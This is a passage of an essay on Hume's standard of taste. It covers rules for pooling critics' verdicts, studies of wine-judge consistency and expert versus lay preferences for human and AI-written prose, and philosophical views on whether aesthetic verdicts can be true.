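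According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Guyer, Stephanie Ross, Galgut and Durà-Vilà dispute Shelley's view in various ways. On the rival reading, true judges are real people, who can guide us even though they have preferences they cannot get rid of. They also specialise, since a good judge of epic poetry is not necessarily a good judge of architecture. Hume's wording gives this reading some support. When he explains how we get our idea of perfect beauty, he asks only for "an entire or considerable uniformity of sentiment" among people whose taste is sound, and a considerable uniformity leaves room for some dissent.

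*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* would include blameless differences between judges in the verdict, though it is not obvious what the poet could learn about his poem from such a verdict.

### A rule with three outcomes

One way to make this precise is to say that a claim such as "this poem is better than that one" holds if all true judges accept it, fails if they all reject it, and is unsettled if they are divided. On Shelley's account, true judges would never be divided, but Budd would expect them to be divided often.

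Suppose seven true judges compare three pairs of poems. All seven prefer a passage of Milton to a passage of Ogilby. Four prefer an elegy by Ovid to an ode by Horace, and three prefer the ode. Six prefer the first of two new sonnets, and one prefers the second.

| Pair | Votes | Three-way rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milton and Ogilby | 7 to 0 | Milton is better | Milton is better |
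| Ovid and Horace | 4 to 3 | Unsettled | Ovid is better |
| First and second new sonnet | 6 to 1 | Unsettled | First sonnet is better |

The rules differ most clearly over Ovid and Horace. Suppose the four who prefer Ovid are in their twenties. One of them grows older and comes to prefer Horace, as Hume would expect. The majority now favours Horace by four to three, although neither poem has changed and nobody has made a mistake. Under the three-way rule, the comparison remains unsettled.

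Majority voting can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose one judge ranks Ovid first, Horace second and Virgil third, a second ranks them Horace, Virgil, Ovid, and a third ranks them Virgil, Ovid, Horace. Ovid then beats Horace by two votes to one, Horace beats Virgil, and Virgil beats Ovid. The three-way rule leaves all three comparisons unsettled, and it never produces a circular ranking if each judge's own ranking is consistent.

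"Unsettled" does not mean that the poems are equally good. Suppose an editor cuts a clumsy couplet from Ovid's elegy and all seven judges think the cut improves it. If the elegy and Horace's ode had been exactly equal, the improved elegy would now be better than the ode. But the judges who prefer the ode need not change their minds because of one couplet.

The two new sonnets are a harder case because the votes don't show why the dissenter disagreed. She may differ from the other judges in temperament, in which case the rule correctly leaves the matter open. But she may have been tired, and then her vote should not count because she was not judging as a true judge. The rule also gives fewer answers as the panel grows, since each new judge might dissent, so its usefulness depends on how often real experts disagree and why.

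### Pouring the same wine three times

Wine competitions can test a judge's consistency by serving him the same wine more than once without telling him. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed four years of such tests. Each panel of four expert judges tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. Only about one in ten scored all three samples within the same medal group. Another one in ten sometimes rated the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold.

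Age, culture and temperament cannot explain these results, because each judge disagreed with himself about the same wine. The inconsistency is noise, meaning variation that comes from neither the wine nor the judge's lasting taste. Tasting 30 wines in a row does not give judges the calm that Hume recommended. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked, so a panel may be more reliable at rejecting bad work than at ranking good work.

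When individual scores are this noisy, medals depend partly on luck. *Are wine competitions reliable?* (Goode, 2009) quotes an analysis of more than 4,000 wines at 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 per cent won a gold medal, but 84 per cent of those won nothing at another competition.

Percentages like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often judges would agree by luck. If two people choose between two wines by tossing coins, they will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa:

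kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If two judges agree on 70 per cent of pairs and chance would give 50 per cent, kappa is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. Kappa can mislead when one answer is much more popular than the other. If two judges each give the more popular answer 90 per cent of the time, they would agree on 82 per cent of pairs by chance, so agreement on 85 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

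Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that treats a near miss, such as a silver medal instead of a gold, as less serious than a large disagreement. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, suggested that an expert should score at least 0.7 for consistency on this measure. Fewer than 30 per cent of the judges in two studies did. The threshold is Hodgson's own proposal, and a lower one would have classed more judges as experts.

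Experts can be unreliable and still be more reliable than other people. Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, compared ratings of Bordeaux wines by 14 professional critics and 120 amateurs who used the wine app Vivino. The average correlation was 0.60 between two critics' ratings, 0.27 between two amateurs' ratings, and 0.36 between a critic's and an amateur's. (A correlation of 1 means that two people's ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) A typical amateur would therefore learn more about their own likely opinion from a critic than from another amateur.

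If critics and amateurs shared a single taste, and amateurs' ratings only contained more individual variation, we would expect the correlation between the two groups to be about 0.40, the square root of 0.60 times 0.27. The actual figure is only slightly lower. This fits Hume's idea that good critics respond more exactly to what pleases people in general, though we cannot tell from the correlations how much of the individual variation is noise and how much is lasting personal taste. Most amateurs could also find another amateur whose taste matched theirs better than any critic's did. The critics may have agreed partly because they knew the reputations of the same châteaux.

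### The luck of the draw

Noise makes judges differ at random, but a bias can push all of them the same way, as the order of performance does at the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels. Leading musicians judge its finalists, who play two a night for six consecutive nights in an order drawn by lot. According to *Expert Judgment vs. Public Opinion*, the economists Herbert Glejser and Bruno Heyndels found in 2001 that musicians who played later in the week did better on average, and that the second finalist of the evening did better than the first.

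Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used this effect to study musicians' careers. Pianists who score highly in the competition tend to be successful afterwards, which might be because they are better pianists or because the score itself helps them. Data from eleven consecutive competitions let Ginsburgh and van Ours separate these explanations, since the draw affects a pianist's result but is unrelated to ability. Their method depends on the jury being swayed by something irrelevant. If a good result does advance a career, a lucky place in the draw may lead to a lasting reputation.

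All the jurors hear the finalists in the same order. If that order makes each of them a little more generous towards the last pianist, they will agree more than they should. An organiser who looked only at kappa would take the extra agreement as a sign of a good jury.

Replacing the jury with the public would not necessarily help either. *Expert Judgment vs. Public Opinion* uses data from the Eurovision Song Contest and concludes that experts judge better than the general public does, whatever one thinks of the experts' criteria.

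### Trained and untrained readers

Two experiments with prose are closer to Hume's own subject. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in creative writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer AI systems have since overtaken, followed the same instructions. Readers then chose the better written of two passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. Three of the MFA writers judged each pair, though never their own work, and so did about 20 college-educated general readers from a pool of 516.

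For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among the MFA readers and 0.08 among the general readers. If each option wins about half the votes overall, two MFA readers would agree on about 70 per cent of pairs and two general readers on about 54 per cent. The MFA readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers leaned towards the AI ones.

The second part of the experiment counts against the explanation that the MFA readers agreed only because they recognised machine writing and disliked it. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 living authors, after which an AI detector flagged only 3 per cent of its passages, down from 97 per cent. The MFA readers now tended to prefer the AI passages, and their kappa rose to 0.67. General readers preferred the AI passages by a wider margin, but their kappa was still only 0.12.

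Part of the difference between the groups may be due to delicacy. In the first part of the experiment, MFA readers marked down passages that the detector rated as machine-like, and the density of clichés explained about 16 per cent of this effect. General readers did not mark these passages down. Trained readers may notice clichés that others miss, as with the leather in the wine.

The general readers could have shared a preference despite a kappa of 0.08, because a weak preference held in common can produce a dependable majority with little agreement between individuals beyond chance. If 60 per cent of readers prefer the AI passage in each pair, two readers picked at random will agree only 52 per cent of the time, but the majority of a large group will choose the AI passage almost every time.

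We can also estimate how often the three-way rule would have settled a pair for the MFA readers. If the two options are equally popular overall, a kappa of 0.41 implies that all three readers agreed on about 56 per cent of pairs in the first part of the experiment, and a kappa of 0.67 implies about 75 per cent in the second. The rule would leave the rest unsettled. But three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so a panel of three is too small for unanimity to be strong evidence of shared judgement. With seven people, chance unanimity falls below 2 per cent.

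Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used the same 28 writers as judges, along with 131 lay judges, and decided each pair by majority vote. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of pairs at first, and the AI passage in 62 per cent after the extra training. In these figures, a two-to-one split among the experts counts the same as a unanimous vote.

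Chakrabarty and Dhillon also asked the judges for their reasons. Lay judges tended to say that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the syntax. They sometimes picked out the same detail. Two independently criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and two others singled out the same image of a blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed.

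Two critics giving the same reason is better evidence than two critics giving the same verdict, because people voting at random will often agree on a verdict but rarely on a reason. But these experts were all between 25 and 35, all lived in the United States, and had nearly all gone through the same few programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention the critic Mark McGurl's view that such programmes teach changing cultural ideas of good writing, with "Show, don't tell" giving way to "Find your voice". Classmates who have learned that explaining too much is a fault will all notice it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement across countries and centuries that Hume wanted from critics.

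In interviews a few weeks later, 21 of the experts also learned that they had sometimes chosen AI passages over human ones, and many lost confidence in their judgment. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and passed over something more unusual. This could be a real discovery, of the kind Hume expected from a second reading, or it could be prejudice, since the only new information was who had written the passages.

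### Two types of reader

In other studies of AI writing, lay readers often preferred AI stories, while literary experts preferred human ones. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that the readers are looking for different things. They combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of emotion. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that person would prefer. They then grouped readers whose models relied on similar features.

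The readers fell into two types. Surface-focused readers, mostly lay people, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. Holistic readers, mostly experts, cared more about thematic development, variety of expression and the story's emotional course. If this is right, a study's result depends heavily on which type of reader takes part, and averaging everyone's ratings may produce a score that doesn't reflect any reader's taste.

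The evidence for two types is weaker than it looks, however. Lay readers and experts mostly judged different stories using different questionnaires. For instance, business students rated film synopses for qualities such as creativity and readability, while critics and writers judged short stories, some from *The New Yorker*, against a checklist of 14 yes-or-no questions. Some of the difference between the types may come from the tasks. The method also measures how much a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader likes it, so someone who loves long sentences and someone who hates them could end up in the same group.

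Marco and colleagues think the two types of reader have different ideas of good writing. That would not make the difference blameless for Hume, because a reader who attends only to the surface of a story may lack practice. Confirming this would require evidence that readers change type as they gain experience, but Marco and colleagues did not follow their readers over time.

### Criteria that unite and divide professionals

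Agreement may depend as much on what people are judging as on who they are. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,000 judgments by 28 creative professionals in 13 countries. They compared pairs of AI-generated advertising images, web pages, videos and other work, and rated each piece for how well it followed the instructions, how usable it was and how visually appealing it was. They agreed more about whether a piece followed the instructions than about its visual appeal. For example, one reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

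Hopkins and colleagues think evaluators should record agreement on shared standards, which they call convergence, separately from legitimate differences of taste, which they call divergence. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the options identically and averages 0.2 when five people rank them at random. For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 at the stage of first ideas to 0.549 at the stage of final corrections, where the professionals increasingly looked at checkable matters such as typography. For web landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.293 at the middle stage and recovered only to 0.333, so by then the professionals agreed little more than they would have by chance.

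The landing pages illustrate Hume's point that tastes seem equal when the works are close in merit. By the final stage, the professionals rated the pages from all four AI systems between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, and they increasingly explained their choices as personal preference. A panel that compares only good work will therefore seem to have less of a shared standard than it does. Adding some plainly bad work would raise the panel's agreement without improving the judges' taste.

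Agreement was highest on following instructions, the criterion that has the least to do with beauty. Whether an advertisement includes the headline the client asked for is an ordinary question of fact. Professionals also agreed in condemning illegible text and a confusing layout, and this is better evidence for Hume because these are faults of design and much closer to his rules of art.

People can also agree about qualities that are hard to define, even without a checkable rule. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, studied about 1,200 concepts that people use to describe texts, and looked for those, such as "comic voice", that one language model could not convey to another in written instructions. People agreed at moderate to high levels on 76 per cent of these difficult concepts. But agreeing that a story has a comic voice is like agreeing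 that the wine tastes of iron, and leaves open whether the story is good.

### Three explanations of the same number

Low agreement shows that one judge's verdict is a poor guide to another's, but it does not show why the judges disagree. Three large pools of judges could, for different reasons, each produce a kappa of 0.4, about the same as that of the MFA readers in the first part of the experiment.

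The careless judges all have the same taste, but each picks the wrong poem 18 per cent of the time through inattention. The impressionable judges also share a taste, but in 37 per cent of pairs they choose whichever poem they read last, and each reads in a different random order. The divided judges make no mistakes and ignore the order. They all agree on 40 per cent of the pairs and split evenly by temperament on the rest. In all three pools, two judges picked at random will agree about 70 per cent of the time.

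How well each rule works depends on the judges. A majority vote of seven careless judges will find the better poem about 97 per cent of the time. The three-way rule does badly with the same seven, because all of them will be right only about 24 per cent of the time, and nearly all the other pairs will look unsettled when they are not. Majority voting does worse with the divided judges. It will name a winner in every pair, but in 60 per cent of pairs the winner will depend on who happened to be on the panel. Adding judges would help when the judges are careless, but it could never settle a question on which they differ by temperament.

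An organiser can tell the pools apart by asking for some of the verdicts again. A careless judge will agree with her own earlier verdict only about 70 per cent of the time, no more often than she agrees with her colleagues. A judge in a divided pool will repeat her verdicts exactly but still disagree with the others. The organiser can detect impressionable judges by reversing the order of the poems the second time and checking whether their preferences reverse too. Hodgson's wine judges clearly showed a good deal of carelessness. The figures for the MFA readers and the creative professionals measure only agreement between people, so they don't show how much of the disagreement was noise.

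Repeating the test will not show that a lasting disagreement is blameless, because ignorance and prejudice can last too. The lay judge who disliked the imitation of Wallace might dislike long sentences just as much next year. To find out whether he lacked practice, someone would have to persuade him to read a lot of Wallace first. If he came to enjoy the sentences, he had lacked practice. If he still found them unbearable, and could explain how they worked and why he disliked the effect, then he and Wallace's admirers may simply differ in temperament.

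## Can a verdict of taste be true or false?

If the reader who cannot bear Wallace's long sentences differs from Wallace's admirers only in temperament, neither side has made a mistake. There may be no fact about who is right in this dispute, although there is one in other disputes, such as whether Milton is better than Ogilby. Or verdicts on writing may never state facts, in which case even someone who preferred Ogilby to Milton would not have said anything false. Philosophers disagree about which view Hume held and which is correct.

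### Did Hume think a verdict could be false?

Theodore Gracyk, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Hume's aesthetics, thinks Hume did not believe that a verdict of taste can be true or false. On Gracyk's reading, a critic who judges a poem ends up with a feeling about it rather than a belief, and feelings are neither true nor false. The worst critic therefore "says nothing false" when he ranks a bad poem above a good one. Hume can still prefer other people's taste to this critic's, because the critic may be capricious and ill-informed. Similarly, a dancer can be clumsy without believing anything false about dancing.

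Anthony Savile, Mary Mothersill and Jerrold Levinson think that Hume treats beauty as a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. A vase is brittle if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. On this reading, a poem is beautiful if it would please anyone who read it in ideal conditions. That is true of some poems and false of others, and it could be true of a poem that nobody has read.

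Several passages support the dispositional reading. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume calls beauty an "order and constitution of parts" that is fitted to please us. In the essay on taste, he writes that certain qualities in objects are "fitted by nature" to produce the feelings of beauty and deformity. A practised critic "discerns that very degree and kind of approbation or displeasure" that each part is fitted to produce. Hume also says that the feelings of people with defective taste "may be pronounced erroneous", which is surprising if no feeling can be wrong.

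Hume's comparison of beauty with colour is harder to interpret. Kivy takes him to think of the two in much the same way. If so, a verdict on a poem can be false, just as it is false that ripe tomatoes are blue. However, Hume says only that we get our idea of perfect beauty from the agreement of healthy minds, not that verdicts on particular poems are true or false.

Beauty also differs from colour in two ways. Gracyk points out that calling a work beautiful endorses it, which is not true of calling ice cold. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), Zangwill notes that a poem has to be beautiful because of its words, its rhythm or something else about it, whereas someone might think of redness as a bare property that a surface has for no further reason.

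Gracyk's evidence comes mostly from Hume's other works. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume writes that "truth is disputable; not taste", because the standard for a judgment is what exists in nature, while the standard for a feeling is what each person feels. Hume also denies that we can infer that something is beautiful before we have felt its beauty. Anyone who has watched one cork float can predict that the next one will, but knowing that a sonnet has the same form as a beautiful sonnet gives us no reason to think it is equally good, so we have to read it to find out.

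Gracyk also appeals to Hume's theory of ideas, which traces each idea to an experience. On this theory, our idea of beauty comes directly from a feeling of pleasure. If beauty were a disposition, we would need to know that objects of a certain kind regularly cause pleasure before we could find one beautiful. But people find a sunset beautiful as soon as they see it.

These arguments show that Hume never defined beauty as a disposition, but they do not show that verdicts lack truth values. It is true or false that a new drug makes people drowsy, even if we cannot predict whether it will. The fact that no feeling is false also does not imply that no verdict is. A shiver is neither true nor false, but "this room is cold" can be false if the speaker has a fever. Even the sceptic in Hume's essay grants that a feeling "marks a certain conformity or relation" between an object and a mind. Whether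 a poem stands in that relation to a healthy mind seems to be a question of fact. In the same *Enquiry*, Hume writes that argument can often correct a "false relish".

Hume considered another possibility in a letter to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, asking whether it was too strong to write that calling a character vicious means only that you feel blame when you contemplate it. By the same reasoning, "this poem is excellent" would report the speaker's own pleasure and would be true whenever the speaker described that pleasure accurately. Gracyk objects that such a report would not recommend the poem to anyone else. Hume saw this difficulty himself. In the *Enquiry*, he says that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, but if he calls the person vicious, he "speaks another language" and expects his audience to share his feeling.

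Hume probably never had a settled theory of what verdicts mean. He wanted to explain how one person's taste could be better than another's, and he could do that without deciding whether the person with worse taste says anything false. Philosophers who want verdicts to be true or false can draw on his essay, but they have to construct the theory themselves.

### The ideal-critic formula

The usual construction is a formula that refers to ideal critics, the later name for Hume's true judges:

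A work is good if and only if ideal critics would approve of it in suitable conditions.

"If and only if" means that ideal critics would approve of every good work and of no others. Because the formula uses "would", a poem can be good before any critic has read it. Suitable conditions include the calm, attention and second reading that Hume recommended. We must also describe the critics and the conditions without mentioning good works, or we will be back in Kivy's circle. For "excellent", we can require strong approval, and for comparisons we can ask which work the critics would prefer.

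According to the formula, merit and approval go together, but it doesn't explain why. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same about critics and poems. Critics may be like thermometers, which detect a temperature that would be the same if thermometers didn't exist. In that case, a poem is excellent independently of critics, and their skill lies in noticing its excellence. Or critics may be like voters, who make someone mayor by voting, in which case a poem is excellent because critics would approve of it.

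On either view, critics can have good reasons for their verdicts. They might admire a poem because its images are exact and its rhythm changes at the right moment. If critics detect merit, these features make the poem excellent, and the critics respond to that excellence. If critics' approval makes a poem excellent, the features please them, and the poem has no excellence independent of their approval.

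Ideal critics could all be wrong about a work if they detect its merit, but not if their approval is what makes it good. Someone who thinks critics detect merit therefore has to explain why people with Hume's five qualities would never miss it. Someone who thinks approval makes works good avoids this problem, but must accept that the same poem would have been bad if the critics had been different and disliked it. Hume's wording fits both views. He calls the critics' joint verdict the standard itself, not just evidence of merit, but he also says that a practised critic "discerns" what a work is fitted to produce.

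### Merit as a real property

Aesthetic realists hold that some verdicts of taste are true because of what the works are like, regardless of what the speaker feels. In the strongest version of this view, an excellent poem would be excellent even if no reader could respond to it, so critics can detect its excellence but not create it.

The main argument for realism starts from how people make aesthetic judgments. Zangwill uses Kant's contrast between beauty and the niceness of Canary wine. If one person likes the wine and another doesn't, neither thinks the other is mistaken, but we think that someone who gets no pleasure from Shakespeare's sonnets is missing something. We also think that believing a thing beautiful doesn't make it so, because most of us regard some of our earlier opinions as errors. And we assume that a work's beauty depends on its other features, so it couldn't become more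 beautiful unless something else about it changed.

Realism explains all this simply, by holding that judgments are correct when they match the beauty that is there. Zangwill admits that this may seem "metaphysically extravagant", but he finds it hard to explain otherwise why people *ought* to admire one thing and not another.

Eddy Zemach argued that anyone who thinks science describes reality should also accept that aesthetic properties are real. When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler or more elegant one. Zemach argued that this choice would give us no reason to believe the theory if elegance were only a matter of personal taste. But scientists may trust simple theories because such theories have predicted well in the past. Simplicity would then be a useful sign of truth without being beautiful, and we could learn very little about poems from it.

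The most serious difficulty for realism is that no evidence seems able to settle some disputes. John Bender has argued that critics can agree about all of a work's other features and still disagree about its aesthetic character. Suppose two experienced readers agree about every word, allusion and metrical irregularity in a poem, but one finds it graceful and the other finds it insipid. They reread it and still disagree. If grace is a real property of the poem, at least one of them has misperceived it, but we can find nothing wrong with either reader.

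A realist can reply that some truths are unknowable. For example, nobody will ever know whether Homer had a sister, though presumably he either did or did not. But we know what evidence would have settled that question, such as a record of his family, whereas Bender's critics already seem to have all the evidence. A realist can also make a weaker claim. Zangwill allows that there may be no right answer when we compare two very different things, and he needs right answers only in a significant proportion of cases.

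Even so, Bender's disputes weaken the main argument for realism. Critics use the same words and argue with the same conviction whether they are debating a question that can't be settled or comparing Milton with Ogilby. Their conviction is therefore poor evidence that a right answer exists.

### Merit that depends on a response

A mushroom is poisonous because of what it does to people who eat it. Yet someone who says that a death cap is safe to eat says something false, even if he sincerely believes it. A response-dependent property is similar, but we define it by a response, such as pleasure, that suitable observers would have in suitable conditions. Levinson and Peter Railton explain artistic merit in roughly this way.

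On this approach, facts about the poem, human psychology and how the two interact are enough to make a verdict true or false. Merit doesn't have to be a property that would exist even if nobody could enjoy anything. Railton describes merit as a good match between a work and capacities for enjoyment that people widely share, and he thinks good critics are especially quick to notice this match. On his account, people's capacity to enjoy a poem makes it good and critics detect that it is good, so the comparisons with voters and thermometers can both be partly right.

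Disagreement is a smaller problem for this view than for realism. If suitable judges remain permanently divided about a poem, they have no common response to it, and we can call its merit unsettled, as under the three-way rule. We don't have to suppose that one judge is missing a hidden fact. But if such divisions are common, the formula will give few answers.

Response-dependence faces a harder problem if people's responses change. Suppose a chemical in the water supply altered everyone's brain, so that the most careful and experienced readers delighted in Ogilby and found Milton dull. Most people would probably say that readers had become worse, not that Ogilby had become a great poet. Defenders of response-dependence can avoid concluding that Ogilby had become great by defining merit by the responses of people as they actually are, which makes the altered readers' pleasure irrelevant.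 But the altered readers could define merit by their own responses in the same way, and it is not clear why our definition should be better than theirs.

### A standard for each sensibility

Alan Goldman keeps the ideal critics but denies that they all share one taste. He thinks two critics can be equally knowledgeable, attentive and unbiased and still respond differently, so a verdict's correctness depends on whether ideal critics who share the speaker's taste would agree with it. A speaker can still be wrong. Suppose the poet likes his own poem because he has read few others. If ideal critics with his general taste would find it derivative, his verdict is false even by his own standard.

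Dorsch (2000), in *The Nature of Aesthetic Experiences*, defends a more permissive relativism. He treats aesthetic values as dispositions to cause certain experiences in normal conditions, and holds that statements about them are true or false. But if two people respond to the same features of a work in normal conditions, he counts both their verdicts as correct, even when they seem incompatible. He does not think ideal critics, or any other aesthetic norm, can show that only one of the experiences is appropriate.

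Relativism fits Hume's blameless differences well. An admirer of Ovid and an admirer of Tacitus can both be right when they rank their favourite above the other, and so can Bender's two readers when they judge the poem. But relativism makes it hard to say what these people disagree about. If I say that it is raining in Edinburgh and you say that it is dry in Paris, we have not contradicted each other. If "excellent" means "excellent by the standard of people with my taste", two critics with different tastes do not contradict each other either, although they argue as if they did.

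A relativist can answer that people usually assume they share a taste, and argue because they hope to bring out a response the other person would have on closer attention. This explains arguments between friends well, since friends often do like the same things, but it is less convincing for a reviewer who condemns a novel in front of thousands of strangers.

Relativists also have to decide how many standards there are. If they divide people into very small groups, each reader may end up with a private standard, and a verdict will be close to a report of what that reader would enjoy after some thought. Readers could still be wrong about how they would respond, so this view is more demanding than the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes, but nobody else's response would count against theirs.

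### Verdicts that express an attitude

Expressivists think that someone who calls a poem excellent is expressing an attitude towards it rather than describing it. The verdict is therefore something like applause, which can be sincere or insincere but not true or false. In his early work, Roger Scruton argued that accepting an aesthetic description need not involve a belief. A listener who agrees that a piece of music is sad may be hearing it in a certain way.

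This theory explains why verdicts are so closely connected with feelings. It would be odd to say, "This poem is excellent, but it leaves me completely cold and I can't see why anyone would want to read it." If excellence were an ordinary fact, noticing it with indifference would not be odd. Hume made the related argument that judgments about morals and beauty influence what people do, and that reason could not do this without feeling.

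The connection between pleasure and verdicts of taste has exceptions, however. We sometimes call a work excellent because a trustworthy person has told us so, or because we have admired everything else its author wrote. A prize judge may also recognise that a love poem is excellent while preferring another kind of poetry. Zangwill accepts such cases, but argues that they depend indirectly on somebody having felt pleasure.

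Expressivists also struggle to explain sentences that use words of praise without praising anything. Peter Geach pressed this problem, using an idea from the logician Gottlob Frege. An editor who hasn't read a poem might say, "If this poem is excellent, we should print it," without praising the poem. If she then reads it and decides that it is excellent, she can conclude that they should print it. Her argument is valid only if "this poem is excellent" means the same thing in the conditional as in her later verdict, but it expresses admiration only in the verdict.

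Simon Blackburn tries to solve such problems with a position he calls quasi-realism. Like other expressivists, he begins with attitudes. He then tries to show how people who only express attitudes could come to speak of truth and error. People have opinions about their own tastes. A woman may be embarrassed by the poems she loved at fifteen and hope that her taste will keep improving. When she says she might be wrong about a poem, she allows that she might admire it less if her taste were better. When she calls a verdict false, she rejects it from the point of view of the taste she endorses.

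Blackburn discusses Hume's example of Ovid and Tacitus. Suppose an admirer of Ovid comes to see that preferring Tacitus is no worse than preferring Ovid. Blackburn thinks the admirer should then conclude that neither writer is better. Relativists would let him go on saying that Ovid is better by the standard of people like him.

In one very weak sense of "true", calling "Canary wine is nice" true is just saying that Canary wine is nice, so even the simplest expressivist can call a verdict true. Zangwill describes a stronger sense, in which a judgment can be true only if the opposite judgment is false. He thinks some verdicts about beauty are true in this sense, but verdicts about Canary wine are not. Quasi-realists want to show that verdicts can be true in the stronger sense without assuming that beauty is a property of things. If they succeed, they will agree with realists about which verdicts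 are true and differ only about why people make them. It may then be hard to say what the two sides still disagree about.

J. L. Mackie held an error theory of value. He thought that people mistakenly treat values as part of the fabric of the world. On this view, a critic who calls a poem excellent is trying to state a fact, but there are no such facts.

### Praising a weak poem

Suppose qualified judges have read the poet's new poem twice, in good conditions, and all think it is weak. Someone says, "This poem is excellent." The theories differ on whether that sentence is false.

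| View | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | False, if the judges are right | The poem lacks the property, and the judges' verdict is evidence of this |
| Response-dependence | False | Suitable judges would not approve of the poem |
| Goldman's relativism | False relative to the judges' taste | Ideal critics with a different taste might admire it |
| Dorsch's relativism | False relative to the judges' responses | Someone else might admire the same features in normal conditions |
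| Simple expressivism | Not truth-apt | The sentence expresses an attitude |
| Quasi-realism | False, for anyone who endorses the judges' taste | Calling it false means rejecting it from that point of view |
| Error theory | False | No poem is excellent, including Milton's |

Each theory treats the judges' rejection of the poem differently. For a realist, it is only evidence, which more evidence could overturn. If merit depends on how these judges respond in these conditions, their rejection settles the matter. For Goldman, we would also need to know whether the speaker shares the judges' taste. For Dorsch, we would need to know whether anyone admires the poem without the influence of something like a misreading or drunkenness.

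Now suppose half of the judges admire the poem. A realist can still say the praise is true or false, though it may be impossible to find out which. If merit depends on a response that suitable judges share, the praise is unsettled. For Goldman, it might be true when one judge says it and false when another does. A simple expressivist still says the praise is neither true nor false.

The choice of theory therefore matters little when a poem is plainly bad by every qualified judge's standard, unless we choose simple expressivism or an error theory. It matters much more when judges are divided. It also affects whether insincere praise can be false.

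### What ordinary people think

The main argument for realism relies on the claim that ordinary people treat some aesthetic judgments as correct and others as incorrect. Cova and Pain tested this claim in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* by giving 60 French undergraduates short descriptions of people disagreeing about facts, food and beauty. When the characters disagreed about who wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, most students said that one was right and the other wrong. When they disagreed about whether something was beautiful, most said that neither was right or wrong, just as they did about food. In a further study, 20 people imagined someone disagreeing with them about an object they found very beautiful, and only two thought that one side must be right and the other wrong.

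These samples were small, and all the participants were students in Paris. In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (2019), Cova, Olivola and colleagues therefore asked a similar question of 2,392 people in 19 countries. Participants described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7 per cent said one of them was correct and the other was not, while 41 per cent said both were correct. The other 52 per cent said neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness.

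The answers varied by region. In Europe, 4.8 per cent said that only one side was correct, compared with 22 per cent in the South and Southeast Asian sample of students in India and Indonesia. In East Asia, 54 per cent said that both sides were correct, which sounds like relativism. In South America, 68.8 per cent said that neither was, which is closer to expressivism. But in every region, the least popular answer was the one realists would expect, that only one side was correct.

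Perhaps people need experience of art to see that some verdicts are correct. Cova and colleagues did not measure this experience, so they used education as a proxy, and found that people with more education were less likely to say that only one side was correct. This is weak evidence against the idea, since a highly educated person may have little experience of art. Philosophers are more sympathetic to realism. In a separate survey of more than 3,000 of them, 41 per cent called aesthetic value objective and 34.5 per cent called it subjective.

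The wording of the main question may have made people less likely to give the realist answer, because if I find a painting beautiful and you don't, we can both be describing our own reactions accurately. Cova and colleagues checked this with 214 Americans. Some imagined disagreeing about whether a distant tower was round, and others about whether they found a painting beautiful. About 70 per cent of the first group said only one person was correct, compared with 13 per cent of the second.

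The difference is large, but nearly a third of people avoided the realist answer even about a tower. If the same proportion avoided it about the painting for equally irrelevant reasons, the real figure for the painting would be about 19 per cent. Cova and colleagues also changed the wording for another 103 people, so that one character said the painting was beautiful and the other said it was not. Of these people, 23 per cent gave the realist answer, more than three times the figure from the main study.

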